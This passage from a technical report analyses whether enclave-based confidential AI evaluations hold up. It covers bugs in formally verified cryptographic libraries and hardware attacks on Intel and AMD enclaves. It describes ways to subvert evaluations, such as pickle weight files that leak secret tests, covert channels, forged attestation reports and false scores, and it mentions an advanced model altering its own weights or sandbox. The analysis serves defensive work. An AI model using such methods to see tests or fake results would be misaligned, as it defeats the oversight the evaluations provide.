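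Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in unverified code and four in verified specifications or proofs. He attributes the libraries to "CE Labs", another name for Cryspen, and argues that the company did not make clear where the verification boundary lay, meaning the line between code with a machine-checked proof and code that users trust without one.

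Kobeissi has a stake in this because he heads Symbolic Software, a consultancy that sells cryptographic audits and publishes a rival to hpke-rs. He had also worked with Bhargavan on the CryptoVerif analysis of TLS 1.3. But he quotes the faulty lines from public code, so anyone can check most of the technical claims.

An HPKE session numbers its messages and derives each nonce from the message number. hpke-rs stored this number in a 32-bit counter. In Rust's release mode, the build that developers normally ship, the counter silently returned to zero after $2^{32}$ messages, so message $2^{32}$ reused the nonce of message 0. As in the Wi-Fi attack, an eavesdropper could then combine the two ciphertexts to cancel the keystream and, with some ciphers, forge messages. The advisory from RustSec (2026), a database of flaws in Rust packages, rates the problem 9.3 out of 10. Version 0.6.0 uses a 64-bit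 counter and stops with an error instead of wrapping.

If D sent a terabyte of weights ($2^{40}$ bytes) through one HPKE session, it would trigger the flaw only if it split the file into messages of fewer than 256 bytes. One-megabyte messages would number only about a million, so a realistic upload would have avoided the flaw by luck.

This flaw is a good argument for verification. When hax translates an addition, F* requires a proof that the addition cannot overflow. That proof would have been impossible for this counter, but Cryspen had not verified the code containing it.

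**A wrong constant in a specification.** ML-KEM saves space by rounding numbers from 0 to 3328 down to $d$ bits. To expand a rounded value $y$, the standard prescribes

$$\mathsf{Decompress}_d(y)=\left\lfloor\frac{3329\,y+2^{d-1}}{2^d}\right\rfloor$$

Adding half the divisor before dividing rounds the result to the nearest integer. Kobeissi shows in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* that the F* specification added 1664 instead. That number belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3329. With $d=1$ and $y=0$, the specification gives 832 where the standard gives 0.

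Kobeissi claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for each $d$ that ML-KEM uses. This is true for $d=1$, 4, 5 and 10. For $d=11$ they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, but the specification is still wrong because they disagree on the rest.

The Rust code had the right constant and the specification had the wrong one, so a completed proof check should have failed and exposed the mistake. The mistake went undetected because the build settings made F* accept the relevant module without checking its proofs, which F* users call "admitting" it. This differs from Kobeissi's account, which is that even completed proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition.

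Another of the four errors supports the same conclusion. A lemma about a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers stated that every output fits into one bit. Cryspen's status table listed this module as fully verified, and the introduction to its *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) listed serialization, the packing and unpacking of such numbers, among the verified parts. But according to the file's header, the module had only a superficial check, and the default build accepted it without a full check because checking was slow. Kobeissi searched the repository and found no automated job that ever turned the full check on.

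A different kind of error occurred in ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, where the F* definition of multiplication computed $x\cdot x$ instead of $x\cdot y$. A setting hid this definition from the solver, which relied on unproved axioms that described ordinary multiplication. In Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026), Kobeissi concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code. This is possible in principle, because the definition contradicts the axioms and anything follows from a contradiction. But a proof that uses only the axioms is about ordinary multiplication, and its conclusions may well be right. The error did not affect the running code, which uses the processor's own multiplication.

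### Where errors cross the boundary

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarizes them, and each type has a counterpart in the example protocol.

| Type of failure | Example from Cryspen's libraries | Counterpart in the example protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Processor-specific code differs from its model | libcrux's ML-DSA gave different outputs on different platforms | The enclave and E compute different hashes of T |
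| Code that calls verified routines omits a check | hpke-rs accepted an all-zero shared secret | D's program ignores the result of a signature check |
| The specification omits a practical requirement | ECDSA signatures had a second valid form | A public log treats two forms of one report as two results |
| Code that joins verified parts uses the wrong value | The ML-DSA verifier checked the previous count instead of the current one | The enclave opens D's ciphertext to find E's key |
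| The specification or proof is wrong | ML-KEM's specification had the wrong rounding constant | D never accepts a result in the model |

Filippo Valsorda reported the platform-dependent outputs in November 2025, according to Symbolic Software (2026). Another platform problem, involving byte order, caused real decryption failures in Signal. Because the check for an all-zero secret is missing, an attacker can use small-order points. Cremers and Jackson found in 2019 that the same was possible with HACL*.

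The same types of failure can occur in the partly verified cryptographic library from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, but Kobeissi considers AWS better at managing them. AWS says its proofs cover only parts of the library, runs the proofs automatically whenever the code changes, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified for which processors.

The consultancy Galois did much of the verification, as Dodds (2022) recounts in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*. *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* explains that the proofs of hashing and encryption cover only fixed input sizes, chosen to exercise every branch and boundary case. A weights file will almost certainly have some other size, so the proofs support its encryption only indirectly.

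### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan replied on 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi's first disclosures. He argued that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a codebase and lets reviewers concentrate on the rest. In his experience, bugs appear in platform stubs, wrappers and interfaces. During HACL*'s nine years of use, the team twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often reported bugs in the C stubs, which make up just over 1% of the generated code.

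He also wrote that each libcrux package documents what Cryspen has proved, that the library is an early release, and that users should ask before relying on it. The company had started making its documentation more precise that week. He acknowledged two recent bugs in libcrux, both in unverified code, and said "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

Kobeissi published the ML-KEM errors in response to this sentence and added the multiplication error on 19 February. He kept revising his paper until late June. Bhargavan's statement therefore predates the findings that seem to contradict it.

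A narrow version of the statement may still hold, because none of the four errors in specifications and proofs made the running program compute a wrong result. But a reader of Cryspen's documentation would have thought the 12-bit function was verified, although the default build had not checked its proof. Bhargavan also wrote that every code change must pass verification again before the team accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skipped the slow modules.

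Cryspen fixed two flaws in the ML-DSA verifier on 4 March and credited Kobeissi. Its hpke-rs advisory (GCVE, *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*, last modified 25 March) credits him with reporting the counter overflow and the missing check for zero keys. These fixes concern unverified code, so they do not settle what the company may call verified.

The two sides also argued over each other's conduct. Kobeissi says in Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) that Cryspen closed his proposed fixes, blocked his account, called his disclosures irresponsible, and then applied the fixes itself.

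### When the extracted model differs from the code

After examining Cryspen's libraries, Kobeissi turned to the hax toolchain in *Verification Facade* (April 2026). A proof about an extracted model applies to the Rust program only if hax translates the program faithfully. The translation takes 35 steps, none of which has its own proof.

Kobeissi wrote small programs to demonstrate the gaps; they are not flaws he found in libcrux. In the most practical one, an addition overflows. The F* model stops the program, as Rust's debug mode does, but in release mode the program continues with a wrong number. F* proves that no overflow occurs if the inputs stay within stated limits, but an unverified caller can break those limits, and the release program then behaves in a way the model does not include.

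Another gap comes from a feature that lets developers state assumptions without proof. Kobeissi's program assumes that a certain bit is 0 just after setting it to 1. This contradiction lets F* prove anything about the rest of the function, so it reports success.

Kobeissi's ChaCha20 example in Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* is weaker. The cipher rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits, and hax's library does not define for F* what a rotation computes. Kobeissi says that a cipher rotating by 15, 11, 7 and 6 bits would verify identically. This is true of a proof that the program does not crash. A proof of functional correctness would have to show that rotating by 15 gives the same result as the specified rotation by 16. F* could not show this without more information about rotations, so the proof would fail, as it should.

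Kobeissi grants that hax genuinely verifies code with bounded loops and precise specifications. He told its maintainers about one gap, involving loops, before publication and says a one-line change would fix it.

### What an evaluation enclave could verify today

The software for the example protocol includes much more than cryptography. D and E need a program that parses and checks attestation reports. The enclave needs one too if it uses an Nvidia H100, because it has to check the graphics processor's report before sending it W. The enclave also needs a library for TLS or a similar channel, a model server that loads W and runs T, and a driver for the graphics processor.

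| Component | Existing verified code | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Report parser | Tools that generate verified parsers, and Bertie's proofs for TLS messages | None of the projects above covers the report formats of AMD, Intel or Nvidia |
| TLS library | Bertie's handshake, and key properties of AWS's s2n | Certificate validation in Bertie, and the rest of s2n |
| Encryption and hashing | HACL*, and parts of libcrux, AWS's library and Microsoft's SymCrypt | Some processor-specific versions, and most wrappers |
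| Model server | None among the projects above | The whole component |
| GPU driver | None among the projects above | The whole component |

Report parsers are a realistic target for verification because the formats are short and fixed. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company now writes new cryptographic algorithms in Rust and proves them correct in Lean, another proof assistant. Windows and Azure, the cloud that hosted the 2024 trial, both use SymCrypt.

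Users of Bertie need to know exactly what its proofs cover. Symbolic Software found that Bertie's client accepts any certificate as long as the server can sign with the key in it. The client does not check who issued the certificate or which server it names. The ProVerif result on server authentication is compatible with this finding only if the model assumes the link between a server's name and its key. If D used Bertie and added an attestation report, an attacker could still divert the connection. Kobeissi also found that a single malformed message crashes Bertie. Either the proof that Bertie does not crash leaves out the calls involved, or he examined a different version.

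The model server and the driver are much harder to verify. Floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results when the processor adds numbers in a different order, so even defining correct output takes work. The driver for an H100 has hundreds of thousands of lines of C and relies on closed firmware.

Errors in these components can defeat a verified channel. Model weight files in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. If the enclave's model server accepts pickle files, D can upload one that reads E's tests from memory and sends them out. Each message still reaches the enclave correctly encrypted. The report also shows the agreed measurement, because m covers the model server's code but not the files it loads.

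A designer can limit the damage by separating the components. A small verified program, similar to the core in *The Secrets Must Not Flow*, holds the keys and controls the network connection. The model server runs in a sandbox that can return only the result R. The proof then has to cover only the small program and the sandbox, but the server can still hide secrets in R.

The proof must also be about the program that m identifies. When D rebuilds the enclave's software to check m, D can run the proofs on the same source. Compiler settings also matter, because they can change how that source behaves. With the old version of hpke-rs, a debug build would have crashed when the counter overflowed, while a release build would have reused a nonce. The two builds have different measurements, and D needs to know which one the proof covers.

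Until recently, much of this software took too much work to verify. *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan's slides for the OpenSSL Conference, estimates that verifying each component of a library like OpenSSL takes many PhD-student years, with 90 percent of the time spent on memory safety for C and assembly. Rust's compiler enforces most memory safety by itself, which is one reason to start from Rust.

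AI systems now write some of the proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which verified a production library in 11.4 hours, for $467 in API fees, without changing its executable code. The proofs cover the portable version, not the faster versions for particular processors. People still supply the top-level specification and a library of trusted facts, so a false axiom like the one about multiplication could go undetected. For a model server, someone would first have to write the specification.

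## What remains of the proof when the enclave hardware fails?

Verified code still depends on the processor that runs it. Since 2025, researchers have found failures in every hardware property that the proof for the example protocol assumes. These failures do not refute the proof, because it is a conditional statement. If $A_1$ to $A_7$ are the seven numbered assumptions, the proof shows that

$$A_1\wedge A_2\wedge\dots\wedge A_7\ \Rightarrow\ \text{secrecy of }W\ \wedge\ \text{secrecy of }T\ \wedge\ \text{agreement on }R$$

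If one assumption is false, the implication is still true, but D and E can no longer use it. They have to go back through the argument to find which goals depend on that assumption.

Agreement on R requires less from the hardware than secrecy does. D accepts R if the hardware signed $(\text{result},m,R,h(W),h(T))$, so agreement requires truthful reports, a secret attestation key, code that runs as measured, and memory that nobody outside can change. It holds even if an attacker knows everything inside the enclave, because that knowledge does not let the attacker make the hardware sign a different result. Secrecy of W and T requires all of these properties, plus unreadable memory and unguessable keys. An attack that only observes the enclave therefore breaks secrecy but not agreement, while an attacker who can forge reports breaks agreement and the secrecy of both W and T.

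### A secret attestation key: TEE.fail

The TEE.fail attack became public in October 2025. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. They built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says it takes about 15.

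The processor encrypts what it sends to memory, but on current servers the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Researchers used this to recover the Intel key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, from a server that Intel's verification rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report for any measurement, on any computer.

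The signing key recovered on AMD's Zen 5 servers belonged to a program inside the enclave and was not AMD's attestation key. The program used OpenSSL's constant-time code, so constant-time code does not prevent this leak.

In the example protocol, an attacker who holds the attestation key $a$ can produce

$$\mathsf{sign}((\text{key},m,\mathsf{pk}(z),n_D,n_E),a)$$

where $z$ is his own private key. D's checks pass and D encrypts W to the attacker. E does the same with T. The attacker can also sign any score he likes together with $h(W)$ and $h(T)$. All three goals fall, and he doesn't need to run an enclave at all.

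If $a$ leaks after D has sent W, that upload stays safe, because only the enclave's key $s$ can decrypt it. Old results are more exposed because the final report contains no date, so someone who obtains $a$ next year can sign a result for an evaluation that supposedly took place this year. The fuller protocol of Schnabl and colleagues allows each result to be entered in a public log straight away, which makes backdating detectable.

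### Why one key matters beyond its own machine

As the diversion attacks showed, a leaked attestation key from any genuine chip is enough to lose W. If there are $N$ chips and each leaks its key with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one key leaks is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each of a million chips has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63 percent. If D required one particular chip, the chance would be one in a million. The real risk is higher than this model predicts, because an attacker can buy a server and spend as long as he likes attacking it.

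Keysight (2025) calls this problem "Break Once, Run Everywhere", because someone who checks a report cannot tell whether a compromised key signed it.

The damage extends to the graphics processors that large models need. Nvidia's processors produce their own attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, presented it as their own, and passed the attestation check while running workloads without any enclave protection. They do not report extracting an Nvidia key. One of the two applications they attacked was a front end for a language model.

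This works because the Nvidia report shows that a genuine protected GPU exists somewhere, but not that it is attached to this machine. Normally the enclave on the main processor checks the GPU before sending it W. If the main processor's report is forged, no honest enclave performs this check. D would receive two valid-looking reports and send the weights to an ordinary server.

### Truthful reports: Fabricked and its successors

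*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, shows how they forged attestation reports without learning any key. AMD's chips contain a security processor that signs reports and sets up a table recording which memory belongs to which virtual machine. Malicious motherboard firmware can keep the table's set-up from taking effect while the chip still reports success. The host can then read and change an enclave's memory, or switch the enclave into debug mode after it has passed attestation. It can also obtain a genuine signature on a false measurement.

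Fabricked requires control of the host's firmware and its hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, but no physical access. AMD explicitly treats the firmware and hypervisor as hostile in its threat model, so the attack breaks a protection AMD promised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack succeeds every time.

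All three goals fall again, because the host can start a program of its own that presents the measurement m. The more careful property, that W stays secret unless an attestation key leaks, also fails. In this attack no key leaks and D still loses W. The modeler would have to add an event $\mathsf{Lie}(c)$ for a chip $c$ that signs a false measurement, and prove the weaker statement

$$\mathsf{Secret}(W)@i\wedge\mathsf{K}(W)@j\Rightarrow\exists c,k.\ (\mathsf{Leak}(a_c)@k\vee\mathsf{Lie}(c)@k)\wedge k<j$$

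The Tamarin analysis of SEV-SNP by Paradžik and colleagues could hardly have found this flaw, because it covers the commands and messages of the software interface. Fabricked exploits how the chip routes memory traffic during startup.

Fixing Fabricked did not secure SEV-SNP. *BreakFAST* also demonstrates forged attestation and debug mode on SEV-SNP, and *STALEUS* (2026) breaks it through a different root cause. The latest attack is *Mior* (2026), which the paper describes as software-only. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior's debug attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 server, and that the flaw is unrelated to Fabricked and its fix. The attacker must also control a device such as a graphics card, as someone who hosts AI models would.

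Intel's TDX has a comparable weakness, but the attack on it is physical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes some writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption does not show whether data is current. Installing the device takes one brief visit, and the rest of the attack is done in software. A hostile host can then give its own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one and get a valid report for it. TDX's stronger memory protection prevents the host from reading other customers' enclaves, but it does not prevent this forgery. For D, the forgery alone is enough to lose W.

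### Code that runs as measured: StackWarp

The measurement m describes the program at launch. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) showed that a malicious host can change what the program does afterwards. On AMD's Zen processors, the host can shift a running enclave's stack pointer, which the processor uses to find the program's working data and the place to continue after a subroutine finishes. The code and its measurement stay the same, but the program continues in the wrong place or uses the wrong data.

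The attack requires control of the hypervisor and a processor with hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core. The attacker does not need to read the enclave's memory. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated four uses:

- recovering an RSA private key from a single faulty signature
- logging in through OpenSSH without the password
- gaining administrator rights through sudo
- running code in the kernel of the enclave's operating system

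An evaluation enclave doesn't need a login service, so the password attacks may not apply to it. The other two are more serious. If the enclave identifies itself with an RSA key, a faulty signature can expose the private key, which an attacker needs for the relay attack on attested TLS. An attacker who runs code in the kernel can copy W and T and have the hardware sign a false R under the correct measurement, so all three goals fail.

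Zhang and colleagues did not attack a model server, and an attacker would have to find a suitable point in the server's code. For now, though, D and E cannot rely on the proof. A verified implementation doesn't help either, because proofs about code assume that the processor executes instructions correctly.

### Memory that reveals nothing: TDXRay, SNPeek and Skyfall

Even a host that cannot read an enclave's memory can observe some of the enclave's behavior, because the host manages the memory pages and shares caches with the enclave. This can expose a language model's input. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and fetches one row of a large table for each token, so anyone who learns which row the model fetched also learns the token.

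Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TDXRay* on LLaMA, Meta's openly available language model, running in an Intel TDX enclave. The host inferred users' prompts by monitoring memory accesses while the program split the text and fetched the rows. According to the paper's conference abstract, a single recording was enough to recover prompts reliably.

In an evaluation, the prompts are the test questions, so the attack exposes at least part of T, even though the symbolic model still classifies T as underivable. Agreement on R still holds because the host only observes. W also stays secret under this attack, because the addresses depend on the tokens and not on the numbers stored in the table. Other side channels have exposed model weights. A timeline on Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted them by observing ciphertexts.

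Hiding the lookups is possible but slow. If the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 two-byte numbers, an ordinary program reads one 8-kilobyte row per token. A program whose accesses reveal nothing because it always goes through the whole table must read all 262 megabytes. Oblivious memory schemes conceal access patterns more efficiently, but *TDXRay* treats them as a short-term solution and calls for hardware changes.

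In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues measured leakage from three workloads on AMD's SEV-SNP: private database lookups, private counts of the most common items in a group, and small programs supplied by users. None of the workloads was a language model. They found a covert channel that moved data out at 497 kilobits per second. Unlike a side channel, which exploits an honest program, a covert channel needs a program inside the enclave that cooperates with an observer outside.

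If an evaluation enclave allowed the same rate, a one-megabyte test set would leak in about 16 seconds, and a model with 70 billion two-byte weights would take 26 days. So T is much easier to steal this way than W, unless the evaluation runs for weeks or the thief wants only a small part of the weights. The cooperating program could be the secret test code that the evaluator may upload in the fuller protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, or instructions hidden in a malicious weights file. A sandbox that only restricts network traffic would not stop either.

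*SKYFALL*, published in November 2026 together with Mior, recovers data, not just access patterns, from AMD enclaves through traces left in the processor's cache. The Hacker News reports that the researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine after changing its kernel to pause at the right moment. A real attacker would have to interrupt the enclave at that moment from outside. An attacker who obtained $s$ this way could decrypt recordings of both uploads, exposing W and T. Agreement on R would still hold, because the security processor signs the result with a different key.

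### Random values that nobody can guess: the RDSEED fault

The enclave has to create $s$ from random numbers. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random numbers, could return zero too often while signalling success. This fault, CVE-2025-62626, is the AMD flaw that the draft by Sardar and colleagues cites. It affects the instruction's 16-bit and 32-bit forms but not the 64-bit one. It can occur without any action by an attacker, and the attestation report does not show that it has occurred.

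The harm depends on how software uses the random numbers. Suppose one 32-bit draw in ten is wrongly zero and a program joins eight draws into a 256-bit key. All eight draws are zero with probability $10^{-8}$. At least six are zero in about one case in 43,000, which leaves at most 64 unknown bits, few enough for a well-funded attacker to search. Well-designed software mixes in other sources of randomness, such as the timing of external events, but in an enclave the host controls many of these.

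An attacker who guesses $s$ gets W and T, as with Skyfall. Agreement on R still holds because the security processor creates the signature without using this instruction.

The same fault on D's computer could weaken the symmetric key D chooses for the upload. Attestation covers only the enclave, so E would have to trust D, and D would have to trust its own computer.

### What the vendors promise

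The table compares the access each failure requires with the vendors' responses.

| Failure | Access | Affected hardware | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus the operating system | Intel Xeon Scalable (4th and 5th generation) and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Both vendors call it out of scope |
| DDRop | One physical visit, plus host software and firmware | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | Researchers informed both vendors in advance |
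| Fabricked | Hypervisor and firmware | AMD Zen 5, with updates also for Zen 3 and 4 | Firmware updates |
| Mior | Hypervisor, firmware and an attached device | AMD Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and 4 | Security firmware in August 2026, platform firmware due in December |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | AMD Zen 1 to 5 | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC servers | Microcode in August 2026, platform firmware due in November |
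| TDXRay | Hypervisor | Intel TDX | AMD sees no new flaw in its own products |
| SNPeek | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD calls the techniques already known |
| RDSEED fault | None | AMD Zen 5 | Software can use the 64-bit form |

In its announcement on *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. The paper adds that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing chips. Current servers will therefore remain exposed for as long as they are in use.

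The boundary is partly a matter of policy. In December 2025, AMD released fixes for another attack that required physical access, although it stated in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack fell outside the threat model.

*Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* states that side channels are also outside AMD's threat model. In response to TDXRay, AMD (2026) recommended constant-time algorithms and programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. This advice is sound for a short encryption routine, but applying it to a model server leaves D and E with a large and mostly unsolved engineering task.

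Severity scores are a poor guide to how much an attack could compromise an evaluation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* scores Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 and lists no loss of confidentiality, although the debug attack lets the host read an enclave's memory. AMD scored StackWarp 4.6, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

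### Patches and minimum versions

An attestation report lists the machine's firmware and microcode versions, so D can refuse to send W to a machine without the latest fixes. On AMD's chips, the signing key itself depends on these versions, so a machine with old firmware cannot simply produce a report that lists newer ones. To guard against StackWarp, D can also require hyperthreading to be off, a setting that AMD's reports include. These checks take little effort, and evaluation protocols should include them in step 3.

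They help only with known flaws, and only once a fix exists. Zhang and colleagues told AMD about StackWarp in March 2025, and the first microcode updates followed in July. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked in August 2025, and it became public the following April. During such periods, a fully updated machine passes every check but is still vulnerable. D cannot take back a stolen copy of W, even if the operator patches the machine after the break-in.

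A version check also fails against a leaked attestation key, because the attacker can write any version number that the key is authorized to certify. The Intel key in TEE.fail came from a machine with the highest trust rating.

### Guarded sites, and who hosts the machine

For physical attacks, the remaining defence is to keep attackers away from the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. An outsider with a briefcase of equipment is unlikely to reach a server there. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might still reach the hardware: technicians and contractors with access to the racks, someone who tampers with it during delivery, and authorities who can compel access.

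This defence works only if the report comes from a guarded machine, and ordinary attestation does not rule out diversion to an unguarded one. The essay proposes that operators sign a statement for each chip they hold. Microsoft already vouches that an enclave runs in its Azure cloud, but at the time of the essay Google's cloud had no such statement for TDX or SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues go further and suggest accepting only listed chips in secure locations. In the formula above, this restriction replaces "some chip anywhere" with the few chips on D's list.

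If D hosts the evaluation in its own data centre, the guards there do not protect against D. D already has the weights, so the secrecy of W is not at stake. But D might want to learn T, so that it can train the next model on the questions, or to improve R. TDXRay suggests that D could learn much of T with software alone. With the machine's attestation key, D could sign any score. A statement of ownership would not reassure E, because it would confirm that the machine belongs to the party with a motive to cheat.

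If E hosts the machine, T is safe and W is at risk. A small nonprofit may lack the skill for these attacks, but the state behind a government institute might have both the skill and a strong interest in the weights. Either host has unlimited time with the hardware, and the vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks in this situation. An inspection before the evaluation would help somewhat, but DDRop's device takes only minutes to install, so the other party would have to watch the machine until the enclave has shut down. The other party would also have to know the machine's history to rule out that someone had already extracted an attestation key.

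A cloud provider with no interest in the outcome is a better host. The 2024 trial used one, Microsoft's Azure. But relying on such a provider brings back the neutral third party that the enclave was supposed to replace. The enclave still makes cheating harder, because an employee of the provider has to break the hardware instead of copying a file. The provider may not be neutral, since some cloud companies, such as Google, develop their own models or invest in companies that do.

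According to the essay, adding hosts strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality. Suppose each host cheats successfully with probability 1 percent, independently of the others, and D and E accept R only if three hosts report the same score. A false R then requires all three to cheat, a one-in-a-million chance. But W leaks if any one of them cheats, so that risk rises to about 3 percent. An evaluation could reasonably use several hosts for a high-stakes score of an openly released model, but one well-guarded machine is safer when the weights are secret.

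### Hardware failures as rules

A modeler can represent other hardware failures the same way as a leaked attestation key, by adding a rule for each. One rule can give the attacker the memory of a running enclave, and another can make a chip sign whatever the attacker chooses. The tool then shows which goals still hold under each rule.

Such an analysis shows what follows from a leak but not how likely the leak is. When the price of a memory-recording device fell from $170,000 to under $1,000, the risk to W rose, but this did not affect the validity of any symbolic proof about an enclave protocol.

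## What do evaluation proposals claim, and what do their proofs support?

A 2026 pilot with one of Google's Gemini models was the first enclave evaluation in which both sides had confidential assets, but it had no formal proof. Hacher, a system for running small cloud programs in enclaves, has a Tamarin proof, but its designers did not build it for evaluations. *Attestable Audits*, the source of the example protocol, gives a one-paragraph prose argument for the protocol's security. The three teams also differ in how closely their wording matches their evidence.

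### The 2026 Gemini pilot

Google, OpenMined, the benchmark consortium MLCommons, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in the pilot. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on two private sets of prompts. One set came from the reserve of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which cover topics such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute supplied the other set, which is designed to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context. The AILuminate test ran on Google's cloud, in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, with one Nvidia H100.

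Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure. One party starts the enclave and can switch it off, but has no other privilege. Both parties check the attestation report, then upload their assets and code. Each may hide parts of its code from the other, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of the listed functions can send data over the network. Once both parties approve the code, the enclave runs it and releases the result to the party or parties they agreed on.

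The abstract claims "cryptographic guarantees" that the developer will not receive the prompts. But according to the body of the paper, this guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding and on the chip's secrets not leaking.

The paper also states that a cloud provider who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data, because no software can read the encryption keys. The claim is reasonable for a single snapshot of encrypted memory, but the TEE.fail attack recovered secrets from recorded memory traffic without the memory-encryption key.

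In the general description, anyone can rebuild all the software above the vendor's firmware from public source code, and each party checks reports without relying on a central service. The pilot met neither condition, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion. Nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because those builds take private signing keys as inputs. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up.

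Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied code that AVERI could not read, and vouched for the reports. The argument about collusion does not fit this arrangement, because the cloud provider was the party that was not supposed to see the prompts. In principle, Google could have vouched for an unprotected machine without Intel's help. The enclave was still useful against accidental leaks into training data, which are much less likely if the prompts exist only in a machine that both sides expect to be sealed and that shuts down afterwards.

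The paper offers no formal proof for any part of the system and does not claim to. A symbolic model would have been worth building to check at least one detail. The secrets travel over TLS, and the enclave's report contains a public key and the user's nonce. In the analysis by Sardar and colleagues, designs that bound only these two values failed all three binding goals. An attacker would need a stolen key to exploit these failures, and the pilot's connection may differ from the designs they analyzed, so the resemblance is not evidence of an attack.

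Attestation measures only the software as loaded. It therefore cannot support a speculative remark by Trask and colleagues that if an advanced model tried to change its own weights or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the instance would halt at once. Their own paper contains a counterexample, in which an administrator logs in after the enclave has sent its report and changes the code.

### *Attestable Audits*: a strong attacker and a short argument

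Schnabl and colleagues state five goals unusually clearly: reports that identify the model and the audit, confidentiality for both, public records of what ran, no leftover data between sessions, and authentic answers for later users. Most would translate directly into the secrecy and agreement formulas that Tamarin checks.

They also assume a strong attacker, who can take snapshots of memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state, and use side channels. Their security argument, that isolation and memory encryption keep physical attackers away from data in use, covers only part of this threat. Starting each session in a fresh enclave without permanent storage probably helps against rollbacks, since it leaves little to roll back to. The argument does not address side-channel attacks such as TDXRay.

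Their prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and they state that all parties must trust Amazon as the hardware vendor. Amazon also runs the cloud, so it is both of the companies that would have to collude in the argument by Trask and colleagues.

Schnabl and colleagues conclude that their system publishes "cryptographic proofs" binding results to the exact model and audit. The protocol described in their prose does this if the hardware behaves as specified, but their pseudocode does not, because it omits R from the final report. A Tamarin model of the pseudocode would have exposed the discrepancy. The researchers warn that real systems also need replay prevention and key rotation, which their listings omit.

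### Hacher: a proof with its assumptions attached

*Confidential Serverless Computing* claims less about Hacher's protocol and gives more evidence for it. The paper proves that secrets stay secret unless someone with access to them is compromised, and that a result the user accepts is correct. It concludes that the protocol has these properties "under the specified assumptions". The assumptions it lists are that cryptography is perfect, that AMD's security processor keeps its secrets and signs only true reports, and that the checking of reports works as a black box. The threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels. The paper also checks that an honest run can finish, so the properties don't hold merely because the protocol can never complete.

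The secrecy proof for Hacher succeeded only once the list of parties who may see a user's input included the function provider, the company that supplies the program. The provider holds the long-term key that decrypts users' requests. If somebody adapted Hacher for evaluations, with the developer D as function provider and the evaluator E as user, D could read all of E's tests and the proof would still be correct.

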